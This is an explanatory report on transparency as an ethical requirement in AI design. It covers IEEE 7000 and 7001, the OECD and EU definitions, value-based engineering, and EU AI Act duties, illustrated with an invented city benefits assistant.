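# Transparency as an ethical requirement in the design of AI systems

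## What transparency means as an ethical requirement

In AI ethics, transparency means giving stakeholders honest, relevant information about a system's behaviour in a form they can use. Stakeholders include the people who use the system, are affected by it, inspect it or have to answer for it. Computer scientists also use the word in nearly the opposite sense, calling a process "transparent" when the user never notices it running. *The ethics of information transparency* (Turilli and Floridi, 2009) points out that the two meanings cannot be reconciled.

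Agreement that AI should be transparent came early. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, cited a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines (87%) included transparency, more than any other principle. The count is now dated, since it was made before any technical standard on transparency existed, and it measured only how many sets of guidelines mentioned the idea. Winfield and colleagues complain that each set defined transparency vaguely and in its own way. A team cannot build to a vague definition, and nobody can check the finished system against one.

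Advocates of transparency give three reasons for it. First, when an autonomous system goes wrong, somebody has to find out how and why. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* gives the example of driverless cars, whose simple event recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why. Second, users need to understand the system they are using. A frail person who lives with a care robot, for example, will want to be able to predict what it does next. Third, transparency supports accountability, since a company or public body can hardly answer for a decision if nobody can reconstruct the reasons for it.

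### Standards, recommendations and law

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body, such as the professional association IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers), sets out how to make, test or describe something. Some standards only offer guidance, while others set requirements. By convention, "shall" marks a mandatory clause and "should" a recommendation. If a standard reads "the operator shall keep a log", a team with no log cannot claim to meet it. If it reads "should", the team can conform without a log, though it would be wise to write down why it doesn't keep one.

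The clause is "mandatory" only for organisations that want to claim conformity with the standard. Making that claim is voluntary, whereas law binds everyone within its scope. But a statute or purchasing contract may require conformity with a standard, which gives the standard legal weight for whoever falls under the statute or signs the contract.

IEEE 7000 is one of two IEEE standards that deal most directly with transparency as a design task. It sets out processes that organisations can use to consider ethical values early in design and trace them through to the system's requirements. IEEE approved the standard in June 2021 and published it that September (IEEE, 2021). It later issued a joint edition with the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, numbered 24748-7000.

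IEEE 7001 defines measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, including robots, chatbots and software that recommends loans. It sets separate levels for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. IEEE (2022) approved the standard in December 2021 and published it the following March.

### Three definitions and one refused claim

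A 2021 paper on the draft of IEEE 7001, a standard written by a group that Alan Winfield chaired, gives the draft's definition of transparency as the transfer of information "from an autonomous system or its designers to ...". The information must be honest, "relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behavior", and presented at a level of abstraction and in a form that are meaningful to the recipient. The draft defines explainability as the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts.

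The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, divide transparency differently. Winfield and colleagues summarise the three parts as traceability (records that let someone retrace a decision), explainability, and communication (telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do).

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, set out its transparency requirements in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised in 2023 and 2024). The Recommendation states that developers and operators should foster a general understanding of AI systems and make people aware when they are interacting with one. Where it is "feasible and useful", they should explain in plain terms the data, factors or logic behind an output, and they should give people harmed by the output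 enough information to challenge it. The OECD calls this text the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It is a looser kind of standard than the IEEE documents, a set of principles without legal force, phrased in "should".

A hypothetical case shows how the three differ. A city gives its benefits officers an assistant that runs on a language model, a program that generates text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. The assistant reads a woman's claim for housing support and recommends refusal, and the officer agrees. The assistant recommended refusal because it treated a one-off back payment of wages as her regular monthly income.

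Suppose the refusal letter carries one extra line, stating that an AI system advised the officer. The OECD would count that as a start. Its own commentary, the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, puts disclosure of the use of AI first among the things transparency means. For the EU group the line would fall under communication. On the IEEE wording it is hard to see how it counts at all, because it tells the claimant nothing about the cause of the refusal. (The draft is a little inconsistent here: a system reaches its lowest level for the general public just by identifying itself as a machine.)

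Now suppose the city adds no such line but keeps a complete log of the input documents, the model version and the recommendation. The EU group would count this as transparency because it makes the system traceable. Since 2024, the OECD has dealt with traceability under a separate principle, accountability. Under IEEE 7001, transparency depends on the audience, so the log makes the system transparent to an investigator who can read it but not to the claimant.

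Only a letter that names the back payment and explains how to contest the refusal would satisfy all three. The explanation of how to contest the refusal matters to the OECD, but the IEEE definition does not mention contesting decisions.

They differ on source code too. The OECD commentary says transparency does not generally require disclosing proprietary code or datasets, which may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome and may be trade secrets. That is reasonable for the claimant but less so for certifiers, since Winfield and colleagues expect that the more demanding levels of transparency for certifiers may require access to the code.

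Each of the three qualifiers in the IEEE definition rules out a different kind of bad disclosure. Suppose the claimant asks why the assistant recommended refusal, and it generates a fluent paragraph about her savings, which played no part in the recommendation. She would understand the explanation, but it would be false. The qualifier "honest" excludes it because the draft allows only information that is neither false nor deceptive. Turilli and Floridi give a corporate example of the same failure, in which the auditor Andersen's work on Enron's accounts produced comprehensible figures that did not convey the company's real financial state.

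The city could tell her that the assistant scored well on its acceptance tests. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why this claim failed, so "relevant to the causes" excludes it. The city could also send her the numerical record of the model's computation, which is true and causal. An engineer might be able to use that record, but she could not.

"Honest" is an odd word to apply to software because, as Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) observe in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, an algorithm cannot be forthright in the way a person can. It is more sensible to treat honesty as a property of the information and to place the duty to ensure it on people. This may be why the IEEE definition names the designers as well as the system.

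### What the system does and what its makers decided

Transparency applies to both the behaviour of a system and the decisions of the people who made it, and a team can do well on one while neglecting the other. The claimant wants to know why the assistant recommended refusing her. A city councillor might ask who decided that the assistant should recommend refusal in doubtful cases, when it could have suggested a phone call. Even a good explanation of a single refusal will not answer the councillor's question, and the claimant will not learn about the back payment from the minutes of the design meetings.

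Turilli and Floridi argued in 2009 that organisations should disclose how they produce their information as well as the information itself. They noted that a reader learns little about a company's ethics from its financial statements unless the company also explains how it collected and interpreted the figures. When software helps produce the information, the organisation should therefore disclose how the software's design puts its principles into effect. Their examples of autonomous software were automated trading and customer-support systems.

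Loi, Ferrario and Viganò divide transparency more finely, and Hayes and colleagues adopt their scheme. Value transparency covers the system's goal and the reasons for thinking it worth pursuing. Translation transparency covers how the makers turned that goal into something a machine can execute. Performance transparency covers the measured results, such as whether false positives affect one group more than another.

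In the invented city, the goal might be to reduce overpayments. Designers might translate that goal into a rule that treats a wrong approval as five times worse than a wrong refusal. The performance figures would then show how many eligible people the assistant had advised officers to turn away. The factor of five is the most contestable of these details, and also the easiest to leave out of a public document, because it looks like an engineering setting.

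The two IEEE standards roughly follow this distinction. IEEE 7000 concerns how makers find, rank and act on values, and IEEE 7001 mostly concerns what people can learn about a system's behaviour. The division isn't clean, since Winfield and colleagues include records of development decisions in the information that can make a system transparent.

### A value, or a means to other values

Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing transparency is. Turilli and Floridi call it a "pro-ethical condition" rather than an ethical principle in itself, because it can enable or impair ethical principles depending on what someone discloses. For example, an operating system that tells its user about new e-mail is disclosing information, but the disclosure has no ethical significance.

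Transparency enables other ethical principles in two ways. Accountability, safety and informed consent depend on people having information. When Ford recalled 13 million Firestone tyres in 2001, for example, drivers' safety depended on the public hearing about the fault. Privacy, anonymity and copyright depend on restricting the flow of information, and transparency helps by telling people what the restrictions are. False, partial or excessive disclosure can damage all of these principles. Turilli and Floridi conclude that neither full disclosure nor total secrecy is a safe policy, and that organisations have to judge case by case.

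In *An ethical intuitionist account of transparency of algorithms and its gradations*, Hayes (2020) holds that transparency is both a value and an ethical principle. In this account, the fact that some disclosures do harm does not disprove this, just as liberty remains a value even though people use it to do terrible things. Hayes treats transparency as a prima facie duty, meaning one that a weightier duty can override in a given case but never abolish, and derives it from duties such as justice and beneficence and from the worth of knowledge.

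The two positions differ less than they appear to. Hayes grants that transparency is not valuable for its own sake, which is most of what Turilli and Floridi set out to show. Hayes also claims that transparency is always good if people practise it with all their duties in mind. This is nearly true by definition, because any harmful disclosure then counts as a failure of duty.

The remaining disagreement is about the default. On Hayes's view, an organisation must justify withholding information, whereas on a purely case-by-case approach it seems to need to justify only the choice it ends up making. An organisation that finds disclosure awkward will rarely lack reasons to withhold, so Hayes's default is probably more useful for someone writing requirements. Turilli and Floridi add the discipline of stating which other value the disclosure is supposed to serve.

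### Seeing, understanding and control

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raised a more practical objection in 2018, arguing that a person can see inside a system without understanding how it behaves or where it came from. Hayes and colleagues quote this point and agree with it, but reply that it counts against mere openness rather than transparency as they define it. On their account, transparency is always of something, for some audience and for some purpose, and it exists only when the audience can find the information, understand it and use it for that purpose. A crucial fact in a footnote that no search turns up would not qualify, and neither would the invented city's log if the city posted it online and left claimants to work out what it meant.

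This works as a definition, but it does not make a neural network intelligible. Winfield and colleagues consider it unresolved whether a system is transparent when people can inspect every part of it but still not understand what the parts do together. They also cite work in which explanations made people overconfident in a model.

Hayes argued in 2020 that nobody should build or use a system that poses a significant risk of harm if no reasonable effort can make it transparent enough. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen took a milder position in 2022. They accept an opaque algorithm if its makers can demonstrate that it will not cause harm where it is in use, though they still count opacity against a system in high-risk settings. The choice between these positions matters a good deal for a language model that advises on people's income, because a city could perhaps measure the harm done by wrong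 refusals long before anyone could fully explain one of them.

Control is harder to secure through a definition of transparency. The claimant may understand exactly why the city refused her and still be unable to change the decision. Kemper and Kolkman conclude in *Transparent to whom* that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience of people able and willing to question what they learn. Hayes endorses what the legal scholar Frank Pasquale calls qualified transparency, in which the makers disclose the details to an expert agency. The agency protects legitimate secrets, reports its findings to the public and has enough power to hold the makers accountable. Hayes admits that the exercise could be empty without that power.

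That admission seems right, and it means that no transparency requirement is enough alone. In the invented city, the log and the letter would give the claimant grounds for complaint, but an ombudsman or a tribunal would need the authority to reopen her claim.

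## Finding out who needs to know what, and writing it as a requirement

IEEE 7000 sets out a sequence of steps for turning a value such as transparency into a testable requirement. The joint edition of the standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), divides the work into four main processes. The team describes the system and its setting, finds out what matters to the people involved and ranks the answers, writes requirements, and then looks for ways each requirement could fail. A fifth process, transparency management, covers telling stakeholders how the team handled their concerns.

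Two people who helped write the standard give the fullest accounts of how to carry this out. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor of information systems in Vienna, was vice-chair of the working group, and Till Winkler was a member. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) is based on a draft, while *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes the approved text. Both papers explain the steps clearly and present the method favorably, as one would expect from people who helped develop it.

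The city's benefits assistant shows what the steps involve. The city and all facts and figures about it are invented. Suppose the city decides 40,000 housing support claims a year, and an outside supplier provides the assistant's language model. The assistant reads each claim with the payslips and bank statements, writes a summary for the officer and flags about 2,000 claims a year for refusal.

### The Value Lead

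IEEE 7000 creates a new role, the Value Lead, who guides a team through the standard's processes. Spiekermann and Winkler expect a Value Lead to know moral philosophy, understand values such as privacy and transparency in technical detail, and have a good grasp of system development. Developers, product managers and executives keep their own responsibility, and the standard states that the Value Lead is not "the person in charge of ethics". The Value Lead helps these groups and the stakeholders reach decisions together.

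The 2020 paper acknowledges that few people have this mix of skills. It also advises against hiring a consultant who leaves once the first version is running, because someone has to revisit the values as the system changes.

The standard names several other roles. *Roles in ethical-software-engineering (ESE)*, a set of notes for software teams, lists a top management champion, a system expert, a risk lead, a moderator and a transparency manager, and also mentions a user advocate and a senior product manager. It discusses how these roles could fit into Scrum, a common way of organising software work. It suggests that the "product owner", who decides what the team builds next, could act as product manager, risk lead and user advocate, but raises the question of whether this risks a conflict of goals. Combining these roles surely does carry that risk. If the city's product owner has promised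 the council savings, for example, someone else should speak for the claimants.

### Describing the system and its surroundings

A concept of operations is a broad outline, in words or diagrams, of how an organisation means to run a system. It covers the components, the data that flow between them, the outside services they depend on and the people involved. Spiekermann and Winkler count policies and incentives as parts of the system too. In the invented city, officers have six minutes for each claim. The outline should include this limit because officers with so little time will mostly accept whatever the assistant recommends.

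Designers need to examine outside services early because these can make transparency impossible. *The 10 Principles of Value-based Engineering* (Spiekermann, 2023) describes a university that wanted to score applicants' motivation letters with an outside company's text-analysis AI. The student who led the project did not know how the service calculated its scores for motivation and personality, and after some research he learned only that the company had trained it on Twitter data. The university apparently dropped the idea. If it had gone ahead, it could not have explained to a rejected applicant how the service calculated their score.

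The 2020 paper recommends a simple test of whether the organisation can get access to the parts of its partners' systems that it relies on, covering at least its direct suppliers. Spiekermann goes further and wants organisations to give up any partner that fails. A city that rents a language model would find this rule hard to follow, because a small customer has little influence over a large supplier, and even full access would not make the model's computation intelligible. A more realistic aim is a contract that fixes the model version, guarantees records of each run and requires the supplier to announce changes. If the supplier refuses even that, the city should probably look for another one.

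Next the team lists the stakeholders. Spiekermann and Winkler separate direct stakeholders, who use or buy the system, from indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never interact with it but are affected by it. The benefits officer is a direct stakeholder and the claimant an indirect one. A team that thinks only about its users will design for the officer, although the claimant is the one who may lose her home.

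The officer needs to see which entries in the documents led to the flag, and which kinds of case the assistant tends to get wrong. The claimant needs the main reason for the decision and a way to contest it. An appeals tribunal needs the record of the claimant's case as it stood on the day of the decision. Councillors need to know what goal the city gave the assistant and how it weighed a wrong refusal against a wrong approval. An advice charity that sees hundreds of claimants would want to know which reasons come up most often.

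The team also has to find out where the information will end up, preferably by going there. Spiekermann and Winkler imagine a household robot programmed always to tell the truth. If the family is hiding a political dissident and the police come to the door, the robot will give him away. A more ordinary example is a benefits letter opened by the claimant's violent partner. If the letter gives her back payment as the reason for the refusal, he learns that she has money. The team is unlikely to think of this in a meeting room, but a housing adviser would raise it quickly. The remedy might be as small as letting claimants choose how the city contacts them.

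Some uses and abuses appear only once a system is running, so the 2020 paper asks organisations to keep describing the context after launch.

### Asking what matters

In the second process, the team puts three questions to a broad group of stakeholders, including critical ones. Each question comes from a tradition in moral philosophy.

Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences, so a utilitarian would ask which human, social, economic or other values the system would affect, for better or worse, if people used it at scale. In the invented city, officers might answer that they would clear the backlog sooner, and a tenants' adviser that eligible people would lose money and never find out why.

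Virtue ethics is concerned with character, so the second question is how widespread use would affect the character of those involved in the long run. An experienced officer might worry that new colleagues would stop reading claims closely and lose the habit of judging for themselves. Claimants might learn to write what they think will get a good result from the machine.

The last question comes from duty ethics, which holds that some principles bind us whatever the consequences. Which of the personal maxims that the system affects do team members think are important enough to preserve in society? One member of the city's team might answer that nobody should lose income for a reason they are not allowed to know.

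The phrase "at scale" matters because a mistake that looks like bad luck in a single refusal amounts to a policy when it is repeated across 2,000 flagged claims. For places with a strong philosophical or religious tradition of their own, the standard encourages a fourth question drawn from it. Spiekermann and Winkler accept that the first three questions come from the Western canon, but argue that most cultures have ideas of virtue and duty.

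People do not usually answer in ethical terms. A claimant might say, "They'd turn me down and I'd never know what I did wrong." The Value Lead has to recognise that this remark is about transparency, and perhaps also fairness. In a test of the method with a telemedicine start-up, sorting the answers took several days. The Value Lead can count how often each value comes up, but an essential value may come up only once or twice. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore tell the Value Lead to trust personal judgement and then check the result with the stakeholders. Without that check, one person would decide what the system is for, based on their own interpretation of everyone's remarks.

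### Core values, value qualities and value dispositions

The method uses three terms for the results. A core value is one that stakeholders and the Value Lead identify as central to this system in this setting. A value quality (the standard's term is "value demonstrator") is a particular way the core value is expressed or undermined. A value disposition is a feature of the system that helps or hinders a value.

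Spiekermann and Winkler illustrate this with security, a core value whose qualities include confidentiality, integrity and availability. Encryption is a disposition that supports these qualities. Engineers can build only the dispositions. They can install encryption, but the security of the people who rely on the service also depends on passwords, staff and luck.

In the invented city, transparency is the core value, and one of its qualities is that "claimants can see why a claim was flagged". The notice the city sends is a disposition.

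Transparency fits a little awkwardly as a core value. People typically want core values for their own sake, and Turilli and Floridi deny that transparency is valuable in that way, as does Hayes. A strict Value Lead might classify it under fairness or respect instead. The standard's definition allows either choice, but the choice has consequences. If transparency serves fairness, a notice that explains a decision without saying how to contest it is inadequate.

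Stakeholders seldom describe a value completely. When people talk about privacy, they mention control over their data and the risk of leaks, but hardly anyone asks for data portability, which European data protection law includes. So after the interviews, the Value Lead does a conceptual analysis to add missing qualities from the law and the philosophical literature. For the city, this analysis would add the need for tribunal records. A claimant is unlikely to ask which version of the model processed her payslips, though her lawyer may need to know.

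### Ranking the values

A team may end up with ten or more core values. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank them, using seven criteria, which Spiekermann and Winkler quote from the standard. In brief:

1. Stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm.
2. The organisation does not use people merely as a means.
3. Its leaders can accept responsibility for the priorities under their own personal maxims.
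4. It respects any ethical principles it has already declared.
5. It can commit to the priorities in its business mission.
6. It preserves the environment as far as possible.
7. It considers existing ethical guidelines.

These criteria help decide whether a ranking is acceptable, but they do not produce one. Most apply to the project as a whole, and none are weighted. Two honest teams could meet all seven and still disagree about whether transparency should come before speed. The 2020 paper therefore emphasizes who decides. Executives must endorse the order publicly, and they should not impose it without the real consent of the stakeholder representatives.

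According to Spiekermann and Winkler, the method does not treat core values as trade-offs. Good design can sometimes avoid a trade-off. Spiekermann gives the example of airport body scanners, which seemed to force a choice between security and privacy until a manufacturer displayed passengers as stick figures. But a careful notice takes an officer's time, and the city has a limited number of officers. When the budget runs short, the city will have to make a trade-off, and the ranking will determine which value gives way.

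If the team concludes that the harms outweigh the benefits, Spiekermann and Winkler require it to consider not building the system.

### Should the team start from a list?

Spiekermann advises teams against starting from a published list of values for AI, although most such lists include transparency and using one could save a good deal of interviewing. The advice is based partly on an exercise with students.

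*From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann, 2021) reports that innovation-management students in Vienna considered a system meant to help older people shop by tracking customers' locations inside a fashion shop. One group first received a list of values that included privacy, and named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. Another group had no list but visited the shop and talked to elderly customers. They concluded that the app's most essential value would be "help" ("helpfulness" in the 2022 paper), such as quick access to staff and less time finding their way around. They also learned that privacy became secondary for these customers once they got help in exchange for their location data.

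This is very weak evidence. Spiekermann does not report how many students took part, how they were assigned to groups, or how the outcome was measured. The groups differed both in whether they read a list and in whether they went to the shop, so the visit alone could explain the result. They also seem to have answered different questions. Privacy was the answer to "what is the main ethical challenge?" and helpfulness was the answer to "what is the main value this could offer?", so the same student could reasonably give both answers.

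The next step in the method weakens the story further. After the stakeholders rank the values, the team compares the ranking with the law and international agreements. Spiekermann wrote in 2021 that this check ensures that privacy ends up ahead of help. The 2022 paper says more cautiously that privacy might rank ahead, or at least high enough for the system to comply. Either way, the group with the list had already named the value that the law would require.

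Still, a better argument against lists is that they can include issues that don't matter to a project. Spiekermann saw a military project use the European Union's assessment list for trustworthy AI to look for privacy and well-being issues on a fighter jet, where neither concerns a pilot in battle. Lists also leave things out. In 2017, when a user said they were sad, Amazon's Alexa in the United States said it wished it had arms to give them a cuddle, while the Russian company Yandex's assistant replied that nobody had said life was fun. The designers were choosing between compassion and toughness, and Spiekermann points out that neither appears on the usual lists.

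*The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) offers firmer support for the three philosophical questions, which led participants to consider more values, and more varied ones, when planning three products. But according to Spiekermann, this research compared the questions with ordinary product planning, so it does not show that a team does better without a list.

For transparency in particular, the best argument for a list comes from the method's own designers, Spiekermann and Winkler, who observe that many end users do not recognise a lack of transparency as a need. An elderly shopper who cannot find a sales assistant knows that she needs help, but a claimant who has no idea that software flagged her claim cannot ask why it did so. The less transparent a system is, the less likely the people it affects are to complain about it, so a team that relies on interviewees to raise the problem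 may never hear about it.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Spiekermann objects to lists only during the first exploration, and afterwards treats listed values such as transparency as "hygiene factors", which any system needs just to be good enough for the market. The standard also lists "typical ethical values" in an informative annex, and the seventh ranking criterion brings in outside guidelines. The disagreement is therefore mostly about order. Interviewing first seems right, because the team can easily introduce the list a week later, but nobody can choose to forget it after reading it. The team should note which values came from people and which from the list.

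For a system that affects people's incomes, transparency should go into the register even if no interviewee mentions it. The interviews are still worth doing because they show what that transparency must consist of. The city would not have learned from a published list about the violent partner who opens the post.

### Writing a requirement that can fail

In the third process, the team translates each value quality into one or more ethical value requirements. Some are technical and others are organisational. They are more specific than the value, which is too general to implement, but less detailed than the specification developers can work from.

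The city's first attempt might read: "Claimants shall receive an appropriate explanation." No notice could ever fail this requirement. The 2020 paper allows words like "appropriate" in a requirement but recommends setting a minimum threshold as well. The 2022 paper suggests sharpening requirements with adjectives such as "easy" or "comprehensible for laypeople", or with figures. Figures are better, because "comprehensible for laypeople" doesn't specify which laypeople, and the project manager will be tempted to check the notice with a colleague from accounts rather than with claimants.

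A better version is: "At least 80% of claimants whose claims the assistant flagged can state the main reason for the flag after reading the notice." Running that test properly is a separate task, but the wording already specifies who needs to understand the flag, what they need to understand, and how many of them must be able to state it.

The claimants have to *state* the reason, since people often say they understand a letter when they do not. The sample has to consist of claimants with flagged claims, not office staff or students. The answers have to match the *main reason for the flag*, so the tester should mark them against the case record. If the tester marks them against the notice, a clear notice with a false reason will pass.

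The city should also justify the 80% threshold, because nothing in the standard makes it the right figure. With 2,000 flagged claims a year, it allows 400 people not to know why the assistant flagged them. If most of the 400 read the local language poorly, the average hides how badly the city is informing that group, and the city should add a minimum for them. Spiekermann and Winkler want organisations to agree such minimums with their stakeholders, because a team that sets its own pass mark can always lower it. They cite consent forms on European websites, where the law requires informed consent and many firms meet that requirement with long legal texts and a box that covers half the screen until the visitor gives in.

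Even a good threshold measures only whether a system meets the requirement. Spiekermann insists that nobody can measure precisely how far a system achieves a value, and this is probably true of transparency. Whether "can state the main reason" captures enough of what claimants are owed is a matter of judgement. The team should expect people to argue about it, but they now have a specific wording to argue about.

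### Looking for threats

In the fourth process, risk-based design, the team assumes that each requirement will fail unless somebody prevents it. The team identifies the threats that could stop the requirement from being met and designs a control against each one.

Spiekermann and Winkler describe three ways to meet a requirement. Management can meet some requirements without changing the software. For example, a big green help button in the fashion shop's app would be useless unless the shop hired enough staff to respond to customers. For most other requirements, a simple analysis of threats and controls is enough. Where health, security or something equally serious is at stake, the team also estimates how much damage a failure would do and how likely each threat is, chooses controls strong enough to match, and records the remaining risk.

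The likelihood of a threat to a social value is hard to estimate, because engineers don't have failure rates for misleading letters as they do for disk drives. The 2020 paper accepts a simpler judgement of whether the threat is realistic. The city should take the high-risk route even without a good estimate, because a wrongly refused claimant could lose her home.

One realistic threat is a fluent but false explanation. If the claimant were told that her savings caused the problem when the back payment did, she would contest the wrong thing.

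As a technical control, the software could run the claim again without the named item, repeating the test several times because a language model's output can vary between runs. If the flag disappears, the item mattered and the notice can go out; otherwise, the software holds the notice back. The organisational measure is to give an officer protected time to read each held claim, work out the reason and write it by hand. Without that time, held notices would pile up until someone switched the control off.

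The software will hold back some accurate notices, because when either of two items is enough to cause a flag, removing one changes nothing. This causes delay but doesn't mislead anyone. A more serious problem is that an item can make a difference without being the main reason, so a notice can pass without giving the main reason. The city should record this as a remaining risk and have officers check a sample of the notices that passed.

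### The value register

The team records all of this in the value register, which links each value to what the team did about it. A numbering system holds the chain together. In the telemedicine test, Spiekermann and Winkler gave the requirements under the first quality of the first core value the numbers 1.1.1 to 1.1.5. The invented city's register extends the same scheme with letters:

| Number | Kind of entry | Entry (invented) |
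|---|---|---|
| 1 | Core value | Transparency |
| 1.1 | Value quality | Claimants can see why a claim was flagged |
| 1.1.1 | Ethical value requirement | At least 80% of claimants with flagged claims can state the main reason after reading the notice |
| 1.1.1-T1 | Threat | The model writes a reason that did not cause the flag |
| 1.1.1-C1 | Technical control | The software repeats the assessment without the named item and holds the notice if the flag stays |
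| 1.1.1-M1 | Organisational measure | An officer with protected time reviews each held claim and writes the reason |

An auditor can read the chain downwards to find out what the city did about transparency, but developers will more often read it upwards to find out why a control exists. Two years on, somebody will propose removing the repeated runs because they make the assistant slow and expensive. The developers can trace the number 1.1.1-C1 back to the claimants and the 80%, so whoever removes the control will at least know what they are giving up.

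In their 2020 paper, Spiekermann and Winkler also say the register should show who took part, where participants disagreed, which executives endorsed the priorities and which engineers are accountable for the choice of controls. They add that the team should reconsider any decision that nobody is willing to sign.

### People left out, and decisions already made

A register can look complete but be wrong if claimants were left out of the workshops. Suppose the city invites only its officers, its IT department and the supplier. They too might name transparency, but they would mean that the assistant highlights the relevant lines in a bank statement. The team would write a requirement about officers, set a threshold, find threats and add controls. The register's entries would all link up correctly, but the claimant would still get a letter with no reason in it. The later steps would not reveal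 the omission, because each step uses only what the earlier ones supplied.

Spiekermann thinks many organisations avoid critical outsiders because they fear losing their freedom to decide, and that a team that feels uneasy about talking to such people should treat the unease as a warning. In the university case, the obvious people to ask were the applicants. The telemedicine team did name a wide range of stakeholders, 20 in all, including elderly people without internet access, uninsured migrants and young doctors who had not yet earned a reputation. But it is easier to name a group than to hear from it, and according to the 2022 paper, innovation-management students found many of the values in that case. A student can imagine being an uninsured patient, but will probably miss things that a real one would mention at once. The city could recruit refused claimants through an advice charity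 and pay them for their time, though people who gave up before applying will be harder to find.

Starting late does a different kind of damage. The telemedicine start-up planned to refer patients to specialists whom other doctors had rated highly. A year into the project, the researchers told its chief executive that ratings could breed distrust and competition among doctors. Spiekermann and Winkler report that he did not want to hear it. He spent another year negotiating with doctors' associations, and abandoned the ratings only when the associations declined to cooperate. This is one case, told by the people who gave the advice, but the pattern is easy to believe because the company had by then built its business around the ratings.

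Teams can apply the method to an existing system, but Spiekermann and Winkler warn that the organisation must be ready to invest heavily, because the results often require a different architecture. They also say a company must meet five organisational conditions, including commitment from its leaders and enough time and money. The standard's introduction, which is not formally part of the standard, says only that such policies make the standard easier to apply.

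In the invented city, the late start would mean that the council appoints a Value Lead only after signing a three-year contract for a tool that "reduces overpayments by flagging claims for refusal". She could improve the notice, and she might well reach the 80%. But if the tenants' adviser asked why a doubtful claim should lead to a recommendation of refusal instead of an officer phoning the claimant to ask about the back payment, the council could only answer that the contract requires it.

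## Checking the legal minimum

The law requires some entries in a value register, whatever the stakeholders say. In the European Union, most of these come from the AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024 that sets duties according to the risk a system poses. It bans a few uses, puts strict conditions on a longer list of "high-risk" uses, and requires disclosure in some other cases, such as chatbots. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, and the rest fall on others, such as the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority.

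Many of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules by a year or more. A team designing a system in December 2026 needs to know which duties apply now and which will apply later in the system's life.

### Classifying the benefits assistant

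Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. One entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The invented city's assistant flags housing support claims for refusal, so it falls under this entry even though an officer makes the final decision. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, uses a similar case to explain that rules are needed because it is hard to tell whether a system treated an applicant for a public benefit unfairly if nobody can find out why it reached its result.

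Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a person's assessment. Software that sorted payslips by date could qualify, but the city's assistant could not, because the exemption never covers profiling, which legally includes automatically evaluating someone's economic situation. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before launch and register the system. The omnibus shortened the registration entry but kept both duties.

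The city's duties depend on how it got the assistant. If it bought a finished product, the seller is the provider and the city is only the deployer. If its IT department built the assistant on a rented language model and runs it under the city's name, the city is both. The city would also become a provider if it used a general chatbot to assess claims, because under Article 25 anyone who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose takes over the provider's duties. From here on, this report assumes that the city built its own assistant.

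The city then needs information that only the model's supplier has, which the law helps it obtain. Article 25 requires a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and assistance that the provider of a high-risk system needs in order to comply. The European Parliament and Council have added breaches of this duty to those that can lead to fines. They also specified what the original maker of a repurposed system must provide, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

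However, the maker of a repurposed system owes none of this cooperation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, so the city should read the terms before it builds anything.

### Documents, logs and instructions

Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date. The documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies, the outside organisations that check some systems before they reach the market. Annex IV lists what it must contain, including the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the test results, and what the system is designed to optimise for.

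That last item matters a good deal in the invented city, where the designers treated a wrong approval as five times worse than a wrong refusal. The file would have to include that factor and a rationale for it. A team can't easily invent a rationale two years later, so in practice Article 11 forces it to record decisions as it makes them. But the Act does not require the city to publish the file, so a councillor or claimant would have to find out the factor some other way.

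Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. Each must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. For most systems the Act does not list the events to record, so the team has to work out which ones would serve those purposes. The assistant seems to need to log at least the model version, the input documents, the flag and the officer's response.

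Six months is short for this purpose. If a tribunal in the invented city hears appeals after nine months, a team that took its retention period from Article 12 alone could lawfully delete the record of the claimant's case before the tribunal had a chance to examine it.

Article 13 comes closest to the IEEE idea of transparency. It requires a design "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, any circumstances that could create risks, and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. The instructions must also cover human oversight arrangements and how to collect and read the logs.

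This duty affects the interface as well as the manual. An officer cannot interpret the words "recommend refusal" on their own, but highlighting the back payment in the bank statement shows the officer where to look. Article 14, on human oversight, also requires the design to let the people in charge stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the machine. Neither article sets how much time they get for each case, and officers with six minutes per claim may never open the instructions, however good they are.

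All three articles serve authorities and deployers, and the claimant gets her information from other parts of the Act. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system is used to make or assist decisions about them. Article 27 requires the city, as a public body, to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use and report the results to the market surveillance authority. Article 86 gives someone seriously harmed by such a decision a right to ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

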